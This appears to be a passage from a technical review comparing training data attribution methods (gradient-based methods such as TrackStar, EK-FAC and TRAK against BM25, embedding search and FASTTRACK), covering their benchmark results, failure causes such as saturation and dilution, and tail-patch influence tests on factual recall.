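| Method | MRR, Pythia-1B | MRR, Llama 3.2 1B | MRR, Llama 3.1 8B | Still wrong, Pythia-1B | Still wrong, Llama 3.2 1B | Still wrong, Llama 3.1 8B |
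|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BM25 | 0.771 | 0.683 | 0.826 | 17.9% | 22.2% | 27.3% |
| Hidden states | 0.790 | 0.758 | 0.965 | 13.3% | 28.3% | 20.2% |
| Gradient dot product | 0.768 | 0.786 | 0.303 | 17.0% | 24.1% | 32.5% |
| Gradient cosine | 0.836 | 0.839 | 0.970 | 12.7% | 10.2% | 1.0% |
| LESS | 0.772 | 0.807 | 0.991 | 12.4% | 14.8% | 23.0% |
| DataInf | 0.765 | 0.785 | – | 15.5% | 19.4% | – |
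| EK-FAC | 0.766 | 0.881 | – | 15.5% | 14.8% | – |

Jiao and colleagues conclude that attribution methods consistently outperform the baselines, which is too strong for MRR but better supported for recall in the top 50 results. On Pythia-1B, four of the five gradient methods have an MRR within 0.006 of BM25's, and three of those are slightly below it. On Llama 3.1 8B, the gradient dot product's MRR is far below BM25's. For recall in the top 50, BM25 scores 0.305 on Pythia-1B and the gradient methods score between 0.465 and 0.500, but the dot product on Llama 3.1 8B is again an exception.

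Hidden-state similarity also beats BM25 in MRR on all three models, and on the largest it almost matches the best gradient methods. Jiao and colleagues classify it as a baseline because it does not estimate influence. The results are therefore at least as strong evidence that word matching works poorly on this task as that gradients work well.

The retraining check is the most valuable part of the experiment because it tests influence directly. The clearest result is on Llama 3.1 8B. After retraining without the examples that gradient cosine ranked highest, the model gave the planted answer to only 1% of queries, compared with 27.3% after retraining without the examples that BM25 ranked highest. With around 120 queries, that is about one planted answer compared with 33. The differences on Pythia-1B mean much less because there are only around 25 queries, so a gap of five percentage points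 is about one query.

LESS had the best MRR on Llama 3.1 8B but left the error in place 23% of the time. MRR depends only on how high the first correct example ranks, so a method can score well without finding the ten examples whose removal matters most.

The published results have no row for deleting examples at random, which makes the absolute figures hard to interpret. Although the original model made these errors in all five runs, some might have disappeared after any retraining, even if the deleted examples were unrelated to them. This affects the comparison between methods less, since all of them would benefit.

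### Why the benchmarks disagree

Jiao and colleagues also ran the same methods on FTRACE sentences, using the same three models and a training set of 6,708 examples. BM25 easily beat the gradient methods, with an MRR of 0.680 on Pythia-1B, 0.797 on Llama 3.2 1B and 0.850 on Llama 3.1 8B, while the best gradient scores were 0.350, 0.317 and 0.465. This suggests that the reversal on DATE-LM did not happen just because DATE-LM is much smaller than C4 or because its models learned the planted facts in fine-tuning.

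The two experiments are so similar in size and training that something else must explain most of the reversal. One possible explanation is word overlap, which is high in FTRACE and low in the planted-fact test. The query about where Pietro Ferrero died has little in common with the example about cheese except the false answer, "Canada". BM25 can only match that word, which also occurs in true sentences about Canada.

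The other possible explanation is that the planted answers were new to the models. They contradict what the models learned in pretraining, so fine-tuning had to change the models a lot to produce them. The FTRACE facts are true and come from Wikipedia, and the models may have already known many of them, which would leave little for a gradient method to detect. FTRACE-SYNTH doesn't settle which explanation is right, because it both makes the facts new and reduces the word overlap.

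In DATE-LM, the documents counted as correct results also share an error with the query instead of stating the queried fact, so finding them is a different task from finding documents that support the fact.

The retraining results for FTRACE make the gap between these tasks look even wider. On Llama 3.1 8B, LESS ranked almost no supporting sentences near the top (MRR 0.010). Yet after Jiao and colleagues deleted its ten highest-ranked examples and retrained, the model answered correctly 29.3% of the time, compared with 39.3% after they deleted BM25's top ten. They take this to mean that LESS found influential examples that the labels miss. That may be right, but again there is no comparison with random deletion, and the drop is surprisingly large for a method that retrieved so little of the supporting text.

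### Results on fabricated articles

FakeWiki could help separate word overlap from novelty, because its facts are new to the model but its articles are ordinary prose that uses the same names as the undisguised questions. But the eleven baselines that Li and colleagues tested include neither BM25 nor any gradient method. They are MinHash, which measures overlapping word sequences, and several kinds of embedding search, most of them run both with and without the question.

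The best of these averaged a recall@10 of 37.3% across nine models and five ways of asking the questions. A summary by Li and colleagues on Microsoft's website gives 35.0% for the best of seven baselines, probably from a different version of the study. Li and colleagues then tested two methods of their own.

SteerFuse, which reached 42.3%, requires no training. It averages the model's hidden states while the model processes a document and uses the average as the document's direction. It then estimates whether pushing the model's internal state in this direction would make the observed answer more probable. Calculating this exactly would take a separate run of the model for every document, so SteerFuse instead adds up the output layer's vectors for the answer's tokens and measures how closely the sum aligns with the document's direction. Finally, it combines the result with an ordinary embedding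 search.

SteerFuse scores a document by how the trained model responds to its content. It doesn't estimate how training on the document influenced the model, so two documents with the same content would get the same score even if the model had trained on only one of them.

ScoringModel, which scored 52.2%, is a small neural network that uses text embeddings and the target model's hidden states to recognise which documents support which responses. For each response in its training set, it learns to score a supporting document above several wrong ones, including the anti-documents, which keep an article's topic but omit the relevant facts. It beat every baseline in 41 of the 45 combinations of model and question style. When the questions were disguised, it beat the best baseline by an average of 13.2 percentage points.

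Li and colleagues trained ScoringModel on 80% of the FakeWiki articles, with their labels, and tested it on the other 20%, so it had the advantage of training on the same kind of data as the test. An ordinary pretraining corpus has no such labels, and the results don't show how well the trained network would transfer to one. The study is good evidence that embedding search often retrieves documents that are about the right topic but don't contain the answer, though it doesn't show whether gradient-based methods would do better.

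### Judging support directly

Similarity doesn't reliably show whether a document supports a fact, so another approach is to have a language model judge each document. *FASTTRACK* (Chen, Kang and colleagues, 2024) does this in two stages so that the model doesn't have to judge the whole corpus for every query.

The first stage happens once, before any queries arrive. A program groups the training examples by the similarity of their embeddings and keeps splitting the groups until they are small. A language model then assigns keywords to each group. When a query comes in, the program finds the groups whose keywords roughly match it. In the second stage, a language model examines the examples in those groups in batches and scores each one 1 if it supports the query or 0 if it doesn't.

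FASTTRACK returns a set of documents instead of a ranking, so Chen and colleagues used the F1 score, which combines precision (the share of returned documents that are correct) and recall (the share of correct documents returned). On 100 FTRACE-TREX queries with a shared pool of 10,000 examples, FASTTRACK scored 0.72, BM25 0.40, and TracIn 0.02.

TracIn's score is much worse than in the original 2022 evaluation, and pool size is probably not the only reason. Chen and colleagues found that TracIn often failed to match a query to a supporting sentence when different words were masked in each. Akyürek and colleagues had reduced this problem by giving each sentence the best score among its masked versions.

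Chen and colleagues also tested VitaminC, a set of claims paired with passages from Wikipedia revisions, some supporting a claim and others refuting it. FASTTRACK's F1 was 0.91, against 0.55 for BM25. One claim was that Alloy Digital's network reached more than 100 million visitors a month. BM25's first result supported this with a figure of 221 million, but its second contradicted it in almost the same words, with a figure of "over 95 million". BM25 also did much worse on FTRACE-TREX when Chen and colleagues paraphrased the queries.

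FASTTRACK's reported F1 scores are 80% higher than those of earlier methods on FTRACE-TREX and 65% higher on VitaminC. These are large improvements, but they fall somewhat short of the claim in the paper's abstract that FASTTRACK more than doubles the F1 of earlier methods.

Both stages lose some documents. Even a perfect judge in the second stage would have reached an F1 of only 0.86 on FTRACE-TREX, because the keyword search missed some supporting examples. The judge, GPT-4, also made mistakes. For a query about the President of the Executive Yuan in Taiwan, it rejected a sentence that mentions the Premier of Taiwan because it failed to recognise that these are the same office.

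FASTTRACK's F1 on VitaminC fell only slightly, to 0.88, when the corpus grew to 100,000 examples, the largest size in the study. C4 is 3,650 times larger. A first stage that takes less compute might make the approach practical at that scale. BM25 is an obvious choice because its top ten results already include a supporting passage for most of the C4 queries. Testing such a system on C4 would need some care because the labels come from an entailment model, and a method that used a similar model to judge support would partly be scored against its own judgments.

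OLMoTrace, a tool from the Allen Institute for AI, finds stretches of a model's response that occur word for word in the training data, which can contain trillions of tokens. To work at that scale, it doesn't check whether the documents it finds support the response. If a model wrote "Marie Curie was born in Warsaw", an exact search for the sentence would find the biography in the toy corpus but miss the city guide, which states the same fact in a different order.

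Users can easily verify an exact match, and a long match makes it plausible that the model picked up the wording from that source. But a match shows only that the text was in the training data. The same words might appear in a sentence that denies the claim, and the model might have learned the fact from other documents. FASTTRACK also can't show that a document influenced the model, because its judge doesn't use the model whose answer is in question.

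### Do the methods agree with one another?

Attribution methods that estimate the same thing should rank documents similarly, which can be checked without labels. Schoenegger and Roth (2026) compared 12 methods in *On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods*. The methods were based on gradients, the model's internal states, embeddings from separate models, or word matching. They fine-tuned seven models of up to 8 billion weights on five datasets, including DATE-LM's factual data, and scored 1,000 random documents for each combination.

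Methods of different kinds mostly ranked documents differently, and the correlation between gradient and embedding rankings was negligible. Rankings were more similar among methods of the same kind, especially embedding methods. Gradient methods still often produced different rankings from one another, particularly when one of them used the Hessian. These patterns changed little from model to model.

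Schoenegger and Roth also tested a looser form of agreement. For each query, they checked whether one method's scores could predict which of two random documents another method would rank higher. Guessing would be right half the time. Accuracy was consistently above 75% only for methods of the same kind. Among methods of different kinds, only word matching and embeddings exceeded 65%.

By this measure, plain gradient methods and the Hessian-based method agreed well, even though their full rankings had almost no correlation. Schoenegger and Roth conclude that methods can agree on the relative importance of individual documents without agreeing on the overall ranking. But the methods may instead have agreed on some queries and ranked documents in opposite orders on others, which could also produce high accuracy with no average correlation. The test fits a separate weight for each query, and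 the weight can be negative, so it would count two exactly opposite rankings as perfectly predictable.

The study doesn't measure accuracy, so it can't show which methods are right. It also covers only models fine-tuned with LoRA, which trains a small number of added weights, and agreement might be different for pretraining. But the results give reason for caution about a common way to save computation, in which researchers select candidates with a method that needs little computation and then score only those with gradients. Schoenegger and Roth recommend choosing a selection method of the same kind as the scoring method. A shortlist made with BM25 is likely to contain documents that state the fact, but it could leave out many of the documents that a gradient method would have ranked highest.

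## Why do gradient-based methods miss supporting documents?

A gradient method might rank a supporting document low because the document had little effect on the model's answer, but at least some misses must come from how the methods compute their scores. Yu and colleagues taught a model invented facts, each of which appeared only in the documents written for it, and most gradient methods still failed to find those documents.

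### Saturation

Saturation follows from the form of the loss. Let $p$ be the probability that the model gives to the correct token. The usual loss, $-\log p$, is called cross-entropy. An alternative is the negative log-odds loss, $-\log[p/(1-p)]$, which compares the probability of the correct token with the probability of all the others combined. The chain rule gives the two gradients:

$$\nabla L_{\text{CE}} = -\frac{\nabla p}{p}, \qquad \nabla L_{\text{odds}} = -\frac{\nabla p}{p} - \frac{\nabla p}{1-p} = -\frac{\nabla p}{p(1-p)}$$

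Comparing them shows that

$$\nabla L_{\text{CE}} = (1-p)\,\nabla L_{\text{odds}}$$

The cross-entropy and log-odds gradients point in the same direction, but the cross-entropy gradient is $1-p$ times as long. For a token predicted at $p = 0.5$, it is half as long as the log-odds gradient, and at $p = 0.99$, it is 1% as long. The log-odds gradient with respect to the raw scores that the model converts into probabilities has a length between 1 and $\sqrt{2}$, however confident the model is.

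The factor makes sense for training, since adjusting the weights for a token the model already predicts confidently would do little to improve its predictions. It is a problem for tracing because that token may be the one that contains the fact, such as "Warsaw" in a biography of Marie Curie.

The factor does less harm in the query. If the answer is a single token, the factor multiplies every document's score by the same number, so it doesn't change the ranking at any one checkpoint. In a document, the factor changes how much each token counts, which can change the ranking.

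Saturation also depends on which part of training a method covers. Suppose a model learned Curie's birthplace in pretraining and was later fine-tuned on the biography. If it already gave "Warsaw" a probability of 0.99, the biography would correctly get a low score throughout fine-tuning, because the model learned almost nothing from it. A method that covers only fine-tuning would miss the pretraining pages from which the model learned the fact. A method that uses only the final pretraining checkpoint does score those pages, but their gradients may have shrunk since the model learned from them.

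Akyürek and colleagues proposed saturation as a reason for TracIn's poor results on real facts. TracIn's success on their invented facts can't confirm this, because those facts also had lower word overlap and removed another possible cause of the poor results. Pretraining corpora contain many similar sentences, so each one may have had only a weak influence.

The evidence from full pretraining is also indirect. Chang and colleagues suspect that saturation affects some very common facts, such as Munich being in Germany. For a query about which country the Munich Symphony Orchestra is from, the top-ranked passage was about the Amsterdam Baroque Orchestra. If saturation were a major problem, TrackStar might do better on facts the model gets wrong, and it does, with an MRR of 0.379 against 0.358 for facts the model gets right. However, the gap is slightly larger for Gecko (0.641 against 0.611),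 which does not use the model. The facts the model gets wrong may simply have supporting sentences that are easier to find.

### Dilution

A document's gradient combines the gradients of all its tokens, although only a few of them may carry the fact. To see which tokens matter, one can take the dot product of the query's gradient with each token's share of the document's gradient. The document's score is then the average of these token scores. (A token score is not the effect of deleting that token, because the model's processing of each token also reflects the text before it.)

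Suppose the Curie biography and a timetable for Warsaw's trams are each 100 tokens long. With invented numbers, "Warsaw" in the biography has a log-odds score of 10 and the biography's other tokens score 0. Each timetable token scores 0.2 because the page is vaguely related to the query. The model predicts "Warsaw" in the biography at $p = 0.99$ and every timetable token at $p = 0.5$. Cross-entropy multiplies each score by $1 - p$, so the "Warsaw" score and each timetable score fall to 0.1.

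| Loss | Tokens averaged | Biography | Timetable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | All 100 | 0.001 | 0.1 |
| Cross-entropy | Top 10 | 0.01 | 0.1 |
| Log-odds | All 100 | 0.1 | 0.2 |
| Log-odds | Top 10 | 1.0 | 0.2 |

The biography outranks the timetable only after both changes. If we only select the top tokens, saturation still suppresses the important one, and if we only remove saturation, the 99 irrelevant tokens still pull down the average.

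Yu and colleagues found real cases like this. In one document about sorting items into two queues, the names of the items got the highest token scores with cross-entropy loss, and the document ranked 1,499th out of 1,500. With the log-odds loss, the words naming the correct queue scored highest, and the document rose to 12th.

Irrelevant tokens can also push a document up the ranking. When the model answered "English" to a query about what language "Présent" is in, one of TrackStar's top passages repeated the sentence "Sorry, this entry is only available in English and All Languages" many times. Chang and colleagues suspect that slightly relevant text can add up to a high score when repeated, especially if saturation has lowered the scores of better passages.

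### Large gradients and shared templates

Chang and colleagues measured how much large gradients and shared prompt wording matter by adding TrackStar's corrections step by step and searching the 19.6 million T-REx sentences with each version.

| Optimizer correction | Hessian approximation | Vectors scaled to length 1 | MRR | Recall@10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No | None | No | 0.064 | 0.114 |
| No | None | Yes | 0.266 | 0.358 |
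| No | Training text only | Yes | 0.290 | 0.399 |
| Yes | None | Yes | 0.300 | 0.413 |
| Yes | Training text only | Yes | 0.295 | 0.406 |
| Yes | Training text and queries | Yes | 0.365 | 0.496 |

Scaling the vectors to length 1 (unit normalisation) made the largest difference, raising MRR from 0.064 to 0.266. On C4, where passages vary more in length, it raised MRR from 0.003 to 0.252. Without it, the search often returned long, irrelevant passages. Akyürek and colleagues had also found it important for TracIn. Leaving it out lowered MRR by about 0.33 with pretraining checkpoints, but by only 0.03 with fine-tuning checkpoints, which is within the margin of error.

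The optimizer correction and the ordinary Hessian approximation each helped a little, but using both was no better than using one. Their effects largely overlap because both scale down weights or directions in which gradients are usually large.

The last row adds TrackStar's task-specific Hessian, which corrects for the template that the queries share. This raised MRR from 0.295 to 0.365. Chang and colleagues set the correction's strength to shrink roughly the 1,000 strongest shared directions out of 65,536. The correction also uses the training text, because the queries alone would have given too much weight to directions that are rare among them. The number of directions to shrink is partly a judgment about what is irrelevant to the fact.

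TrackStar was still sensitive to wording after the correction. Its MRR fell to 0.331 when Chang and colleagues shortened the prompts to forms such as "Marie Curie was born in", and to 0.299 with prompts like "The birthplace of Marie Curie is". BM25 stayed between 0.592 and 0.617 across all three sets of prompts. Large gradients and templates therefore explain only part of the gap between gradient methods and word search.

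### A controlled test of the causes

Benchmarks such as FTRACE-TREX and DATE-LM differ in so many ways that comparing their results can't isolate a cause. Yu and colleagues built the Controlled Attribution Benchmark (CATT) to separately vary the number of documents per fact, the number of facts and the presence of misleading documents. They used two tasks to teach invented facts to Qwen3.5-4B, an existing 4-billion-weight language model.

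In the first, Function Bindings, each fact is a made-up function that returns the same value for every number. Yu and colleagues added each function's name and value to the model's vocabulary as new tokens, so pretraining can't have taught the model anything about them. Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote the documents in seven styles, including tutorials, test files and cheat sheets, at about 140 words each. Queries have the form "The output of f(67) is", with inputs from 1 to 100. The documents never use the phrase "the output of" or any input in that range, so to answer correctly, the model has to apply what it learned instead of repeating a sentence.

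For some training sets, Yu and colleagues added one distractor for each document. A distractor is a single line that copies the query's format and ends in the same value, but names a different function. It doesn't support the queried fact, but training on it could still have made the model more likely to give that value after "The output of".

The second task, Rule Routings, teaches rules such as "suitcases with a red strap go to the Birch queue, and all others go to Cedar". Each document states a rule in words and gives eight worked cases. Queries use a new noun, such as "valise", and a combination of properties that no document contains. This task has no distractors.

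Yu and colleagues trained models with 25, 50 or 100 facts and up to 50 documents per fact. They repeated each combination with three random orderings of the data. The table gives recall in the top $N$ results, where $N$ is the number of documents per fact, for Function Bindings with 50 facts and no distractors. A random ranking would score 0.02.

| Method | 1 document per fact | 5 | 10 | 30 | 50 |
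|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BM25 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| TRAK, 4,000 numbers per gradient | 0.88 | 0.53 | 0.24 | 0.08 | 0.07 |
| TRAK, 126,976 numbers per gradient | 0.97 | 0.96 | 0.84 | 0.52 | 0.51 |
| EK-FAC | 0.70 | 0.74 | 0.67 | 0.37 | 0.45 |
| TrackStar | 0.22 | 0.09 | 0.15 | 0.13 | 0.14 |
| Gradient dot product | 0.01 | 0.03 | 0.12 | 0.09 | 0.11 |

TRAK's recall fell from about 0.9 to below 0.1 as the number of documents per fact rose from 1 to 50. Yu and colleagues attribute such failures to dilution, but the second TRAK row suggests that compression caused much of this one, since keeping more numbers per gradient raised recall at 50 documents from 0.07 to 0.51. Cross-entropy can't be the main cause, because TRAK already uses log-odds gradients. TRAK does multiply each document's score by one minus the average probability of its tokens, but removing that factor made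 almost no difference here.

The number of times the model sees each document also changes along each row. Yu and colleagues kept training at about 1,000 steps, so the model saw each document 200 times when there was one per fact, but only 4 times when there were 50. This makes it hard to separate the effect of having more documents from the effect of repeating each one less often.

The distractors did more damage, reducing TRAK's recall to 0.01 or less at every number of documents and EK-FAC's average from 0.59 to 0.06. Here TRAK's extra factor put a distractor first for every query. The model had memorised the real documents, so the factor was only about 0.008 for them but 0.17 to 0.20 for the distractors. BM25's recall was still 0.89 with 50 documents per fact, because only the real documents contain the queried function's name.

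On Rule Routings, no gradient method had a recall above 0.32, and BM25 again scored 1.00. The number of facts generally mattered less, but EK-FAC's recall fell from 0.67 to 0.22 when the number of functions doubled from 50 to 100, with 10 documents each.

### What changing the loss and selecting tokens achieved

Yu and colleagues then made the two changes from the Warsaw example, using log-odds gradients and averaging only each document's ten highest token scores. The clearest result was for the gradient dot product on one model, trained with distractors and 50 documents per fact. Recall was 0.01 with neither change, 0.35 with the log-odds loss alone, 0.30 with top-token scoring alone, and 1.00 with both.

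The averages over different numbers of documents per fact are less tidy:

| Task | Method | Usual scoring | Top 10 tokens | Log-odds | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Function Bindings | Gradient dot product | 0.07 | 0.12 | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| | EK-FAC | 0.59 | 0.89 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| | TrackStar | 0.14 | 0.22 | 0.91 | 0.96 |
| With distractors | Gradient dot product | 0.00 | 0.14 | 0.05 | 0.99 |
| | EK-FAC | 0.06 | 0.87 | 0.18 | 1.00 |
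| | TrackStar | 0.03 | 0.05 | 0.18 | 0.13 |
| Rule Routings | Gradient dot product | 0.04 | 0.05 | 0.22 | 0.31 |
| | EK-FAC | 0.19 | 0.35 | 0.48 | 0.55 |
| | TrackStar | 0.07 | 0.13 | 0.18 | 0.32 |

Without distractors, the log-odds loss alone almost completely fixed the misses on Function Bindings. This is the best evidence that saturation causes misses, because the model, documents and queries stayed the same. It also means dilution did little harm there once saturation was gone.

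With distractors, most methods needed both changes, partly because of document length. A distractor has about 12 tokens and a real document about 240, so a token score of 12 adds 1 to a distractor's average but only 0.05 to a real document's. Much of the apparent dilution in this setting comes from dividing by length. When Yu and colleagues summed the log-odds token scores instead of averaging them, the gradient dot product's recall rose from 0.05 to 0.85 without discarding any tokens.

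TrackStar's performance didn't recover with distractors. Yu and colleagues suspect that its unit normalisation favours short documents, but they haven't confirmed this. They tested a version without the optimizer correction or the task-specific Hessian, so the result doesn't show how well the full method would perform.

Function Bindings is an unusually easy case for these changes. The log-odds loss gives more weight to answer tokens, and in this task each answer belongs to only one function, so any document containing the answer supports the fact, apart from the distractors. The distractors contain the answer only once, while the real documents repeat it for several inputs, which may make the two easier to separate with top-token scoring. "Warsaw", by contrast, appears in a huge number of documents that don't mention Marie Curie. Rule Routings is more realistic in this respect because every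 document names both queues, and even the best gradient method recovered only 55% of the supporting documents there.

### Whether the fixes would work on pretraining

CATT uses LoRA fine-tuning instead of pretraining, and every answer is a single token. The fine-tuning also lowered accuracy on MMLU-Pro, a test of general knowledge and reasoning, from 49.5% to between 19.7% and 33.9% in the models that Yu and colleagues checked.

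Choosing how many top tokens to use is also hard. Ten worked well for Function Bindings, but Rule Routings did better with more, and an ordinary corpus has no labels to guide the choice. Top-token scoring also needs a separate vector for each token to handle new queries without recomputing gradients. C4 has about 440 times as many tokens as passages, so TrackStar's 87-terabyte index would grow by roughly that factor.

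The log-odds loss may not help at all. In Chang and colleagues' T-REx search, TRAK had an MRR of 0.001 when it applied its confidence factor, $1-p$, once per document, and 0.122 when it applied the factor to each token. Multiplying each token's log-odds gradient by $1-p$ gives the cross-entropy gradient, so the version closer to cross-entropy did much better. TrackStar got almost the same MRR with log-odds gradients as with cross-entropy (0.293 and 0.295), but Chang and colleagues restored the $1-p$ factor for each token there too, so that experiment doesn't show what would happen without it.

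The difference probably depends on which tokens the model predicts confidently. In CATT's distractor task, the models gave tokens in the real documents an average probability of about 0.99, so cross-entropy suppressed the answer along with almost everything else. In the T-REx sentences, the average never exceeded about 0.4. Many of the tokens that models predict confidently in ordinary text are probably word endings and parts of common phrases. Suppressing these is useful, and the log-odds loss would bring them back. The log-odds loss did help in a retraining test on FTRACE-TREX, so its benefit isn't limited to invented facts, but that model had also been fine-tuned on the documents being traced.

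## Which documents influence a factual answer without stating it?

Even with these corrections, a gradient method's top results for a fact include many documents that don't state it. Some are clearly mistakes, but others make the model more likely to give the answer. Chang and colleagues measured this effect by training the model slightly further on each passage a method retrieved.

### The tail-patch test

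The test trains the final pretrained model for one more step on a single retrieved passage, with the same settings as in pretraining, and measures how much the probability of the correct answer changes. The tail-patch score is the average change over the top ten passages for each query, then over all 5,415 queries. In the earlier example with two weights, one step on the biography raised the probability of "Warsaw" from 0.40 to about 0.43.

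The table gives the scores for the 8-billion-weight model, in percentage points.

| Passages used for the step | T-REx, first result only | T-REx, top ten | C4, top ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labelled supporting sentences | 0.89 | 0.52 | – |
| BM25 | 0.81 | 0.41 | 0.83 |
| Gecko | 0.94 | 0.31 | 0.54 |
| TrackStar | 1.90 | 0.90 | 2.11 |

TrackStar's passages raised the probability about twice as much as BM25's on T-REx and 2.5 times as much on C4. They also had more effect than sentences that T-REx labels as stating the fact. TrackStar's passages still had the largest effect when Chang and colleagues reworded the prompts.

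A T-REx fact has only 2.5 labelled sentences on average, so most of the top ten results must be other sentences. Using only the first result avoids this problem. BM25 and Gecko then score about the same as the labelled sentences, while TrackStar still scores twice as high.

The T-REx sentences are Wikipedia text used as a proxy for the training data, so their scores measure how a new sentence would affect the model. The C4 scores are for passages the model did train on, but they still overstate the effect of one more appearance in the corpus, because a tail-patch step uses one passage while an ordinary pretraining step averaged over 1,024 sequences.

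The score also depends on how sure the model already is. For an answer that is a single token with probability $p$, and ignoring the optimizer's adjustments, the change after a small step is roughly

$$\Delta p \approx -p\,\Delta L(q) \approx \eta\,p\,\nabla L(q)\cdot\nabla L(d) = \eta\,p(1-p)\,\nabla L_{\text{odds}}(q)\cdot\nabla L(d)$$

The factor $p(1-p)$ is 0.25 when $p$ is 0.5, but about 0.01 when $p$ is 0.99 or 0.01. The average therefore mostly reflects facts the model is unsure about. As expected, TrackStar's score on T-REx was lower for facts the model got right (0.69) than for facts it got wrong (1.42).

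Later papers changed the test, so their scores aren't comparable with these. For example, *Learning to Weight Parameters for Training Data Attribution* (2025) takes one training step on all the top documents together and reports the change in log-probability.

### What the influential passages contain

Chang and colleagues sorted TrackStar's top ten C4 passages into four groups: those that entail the fact, mention both entities without entailing it, mention only one entity, or mention neither. The entailment model picked out the first group, and a program assigned the rest by matching names. They also counted partial matches, such as a shared surname.

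For facts of moderate frequency, whose subject and object appear together in 100 to 1,000 passages, close to 40% of the top ten passages entailed the fact. Another 40% or so partially matched at least one entity, and around 20% had no obvious connection. The entailment model's errors probably don't change these shares much. At the error rates from the hand check, about 5% of all the passages would be wrongly classified as entailing the fact, and about 7% wrongly classified as not entailing it.

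Partial matches were more common for rarer facts. Entailing passages and name matches both became less common for facts with 10,000 or more occurrences. Saturation may be one reason. Another is that some of these "facts" are accidents of string matching, such as the country where "City" is located.

The top passage for a query can be only loosely connected to the fact. Chang and colleagues printed the top passage for each of ten randomly chosen queries, and only one of those passages clearly states the fact. It calls Fran Drescher the star of *Happily Divorced*.

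A model's prior is its tendency to give a certain answer whatever the subject is. If a corpus mentions Warsaw often, "Warsaw" may become a likelier answer to any question about a birthplace, including Marie Curie's. Chang and colleagues found that 62% of TrackStar's passages contained at least part of the answer's name, and they think it plausible that these passages strengthen the prior for that answer.

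A passage can also influence an answer by reinforcing the relation in the query. For a query about whom Disneyland is named after, the top passage was about Gerlaw City, a place "named after Robert Gerlaw". It mentions neither Disneyland nor Walt Disney, but it also describes a place named after a person.

Some correct answers may be guesses based on names. The model correctly answered that Alemayehu Shumye died in Addis Ababa. The first passage TrackStar retrieved was a biography of a different Alemayehu, a political scientist in California who writes about human rights in Ethiopia. The second was a comment on a song whose title includes both "Addis Ababa" and "Alemayehu". Neither passage mentions Shumye. The model may have associated the first name with Ethiopia and guessed the capital. If so, it passed the usual test of factual recall without having learned where he died.

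Some top-ranked passages are noise. For a query about the city where Cadillac was formed, the top passage advertised a podcast about comics and 1990s nostalgia and mentioned neither the company nor Detroit. Chang and colleagues found relatively few passages this irrelevant.

### Tracing wrong answers

The results so far all come from tracing the correct answer. To find the source of an error, one has to trace the answer the model gave instead. Chang and colleagues did this for the 1,592 queries that the 8-billion-parameter model got wrong.

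Many of the 28.5% of these answers that had an entailing passage in the top ten were also correct. For instance, the answer key listed Ricky Gervais as a comedian, the model answered "actor", and the top passage described him as both. The entailing passages made up 7.1% of all the passages and were concentrated in a minority of queries, with about 2.5 for each query that had any.

The 28.5% figure is probably somewhat too high. Entailing passages are rare here, so false positives will make up a larger share of the passages labelled as entailing than they did in the hand check.

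About 40% of the apparent errors came from the test. When Chang and colleagues prepared these queries for release, they removed clearly ambiguous prompts and answers that didn't follow the template, which left 966 queries. Anyone using tracing to debug a model would have to do similar cleaning first.

Passages that only partly matched the query were much more common than entailing ones. Chang and colleagues infer that when the model is wrong, it is often guessing from partial information. Wrong answers are also the clearest case in which the influential text can't have stated the answer, because if no document in the corpus states a false answer, the model must have got it from text about something else.

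### Factual questions in a study of reasoning

In *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Ruis, Mozes and colleagues (2024) used EK-FAC to find documents that influenced the answers of two production models, the 7-billion and 35-billion-weight versions of Cohere's Command R, and checked whether those documents stated the answers. They mainly studied mathematical reasoning, but they also gave each model 40 factual questions, such as which mountain is the tallest in the world. They chose the questions so that each model got half of them right.

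Calculating the influence of every pretraining document would have taken about as much compute as pretraining. Ruis and colleagues therefore ranked a sample of 5 million documents, each 512 tokens long, by influence. For each question, they searched the top 500 documents for the answer, using keywords and a larger language model, and checked the matches by hand.

Researchers found the answer in the top 500 documents for 55% of the factual questions with the smaller model and 30% with the larger one. These rates are far above chance. If 100 documents in the sample contained an answer, a random 500 would include one of them only about 1% of the time. Some of the answers were in Spanish or Portuguese documents, which an English word search could easily miss.

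However, very few of the influential documents contained the answer. With the smaller model, Ruis and colleagues counted 30 answers in the 20,000 top-ranked documents for all 40 questions, so at most 30 of those documents contained one. One reason may be that the sample had few such documents. Some of the questions were about obscure facts, such as the year the Beinecke Library opened, and the sample could easily have missed a document that states such a fact.

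The study also compared rankings between questions. A document's influence on one factual question was mostly uncorrelated with its influence on another, but documents tended to have similar influence on different maths problems of the same type. The general lack of correlation between factual questions makes it less likely that most of the influence on factual answers came from generic text, such as pages of questions and answers, because the same documents should then have ranked high for many questions.

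### Real influence or estimation error?

These findings may mean that models draw on text that doesn't state a fact, in which case a good attribution method should return that text. Alternatively, much of the gap between influence and support may be estimation error, and a better method would return more documents that state the fact.

The tail-patch scores are the best evidence for real influence. They measure changes in the answer's probability, and a ranking full of irrelevant passages would be unlikely to raise that probability more than sentences that state the fact. Jiao and colleagues also report that removing the training data that attribution methods identified changed a model's factual predictions the most, which suggests that the scores track real influence.

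The evidence for estimation error is also strong. In the tests by Yu and colleagues, where only certain documents could have taught the invented facts, changing how the method scored tokens recovered many documents it had missed. On T-REx, longer gradient vectors raised both TrackStar's MRR and its tail-patch score. If almost none of the most influential passages stated the fact, more accurate estimates shouldn't have brought more supporting sentences to the top.

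*LoRIF* (2026) indicates how large the errors are, using a test in which researchers repeatedly retrain a small model on random parts of its training data, then check how well a method's scores predict the changes in output. A perfect result would be 1, although random variation between training runs makes that hard to reach. On GPT-2 small (124 million weights), TrackStar scored 0.13 with 36 gigabytes of stored gradients and 0.26 with 575. EK-FAC, which recomputes the gradients instead of storing them, scored 0.39.

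The paper's method compresses gradients more efficiently, so it can keep more of their detail. On OLMo-3-7B, its best version found more influential examples than LoGRA, an earlier method, with a tail-patch score of 0.99 points against 0.55. A language model judge also rated its top results as more relevant to the query, at an average of 3.04 out of 5 compared with 2.49. But these were fine-tuning examples, and an example can be relevant without stating the answer.

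Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026), in *Under the Influence*, trained one GPT-2-style model on 4.8 billion tokens of Wikipedia and another on the same text without the sentences relevant to certain facts. They then traced 261 facts that only the first model had learned. The difference between the models was direct evidence that the removed sentences mattered. Each fact had at least ten sentences mentioning both its subject and its object, so an attribution method could have filled its top ten results with them.

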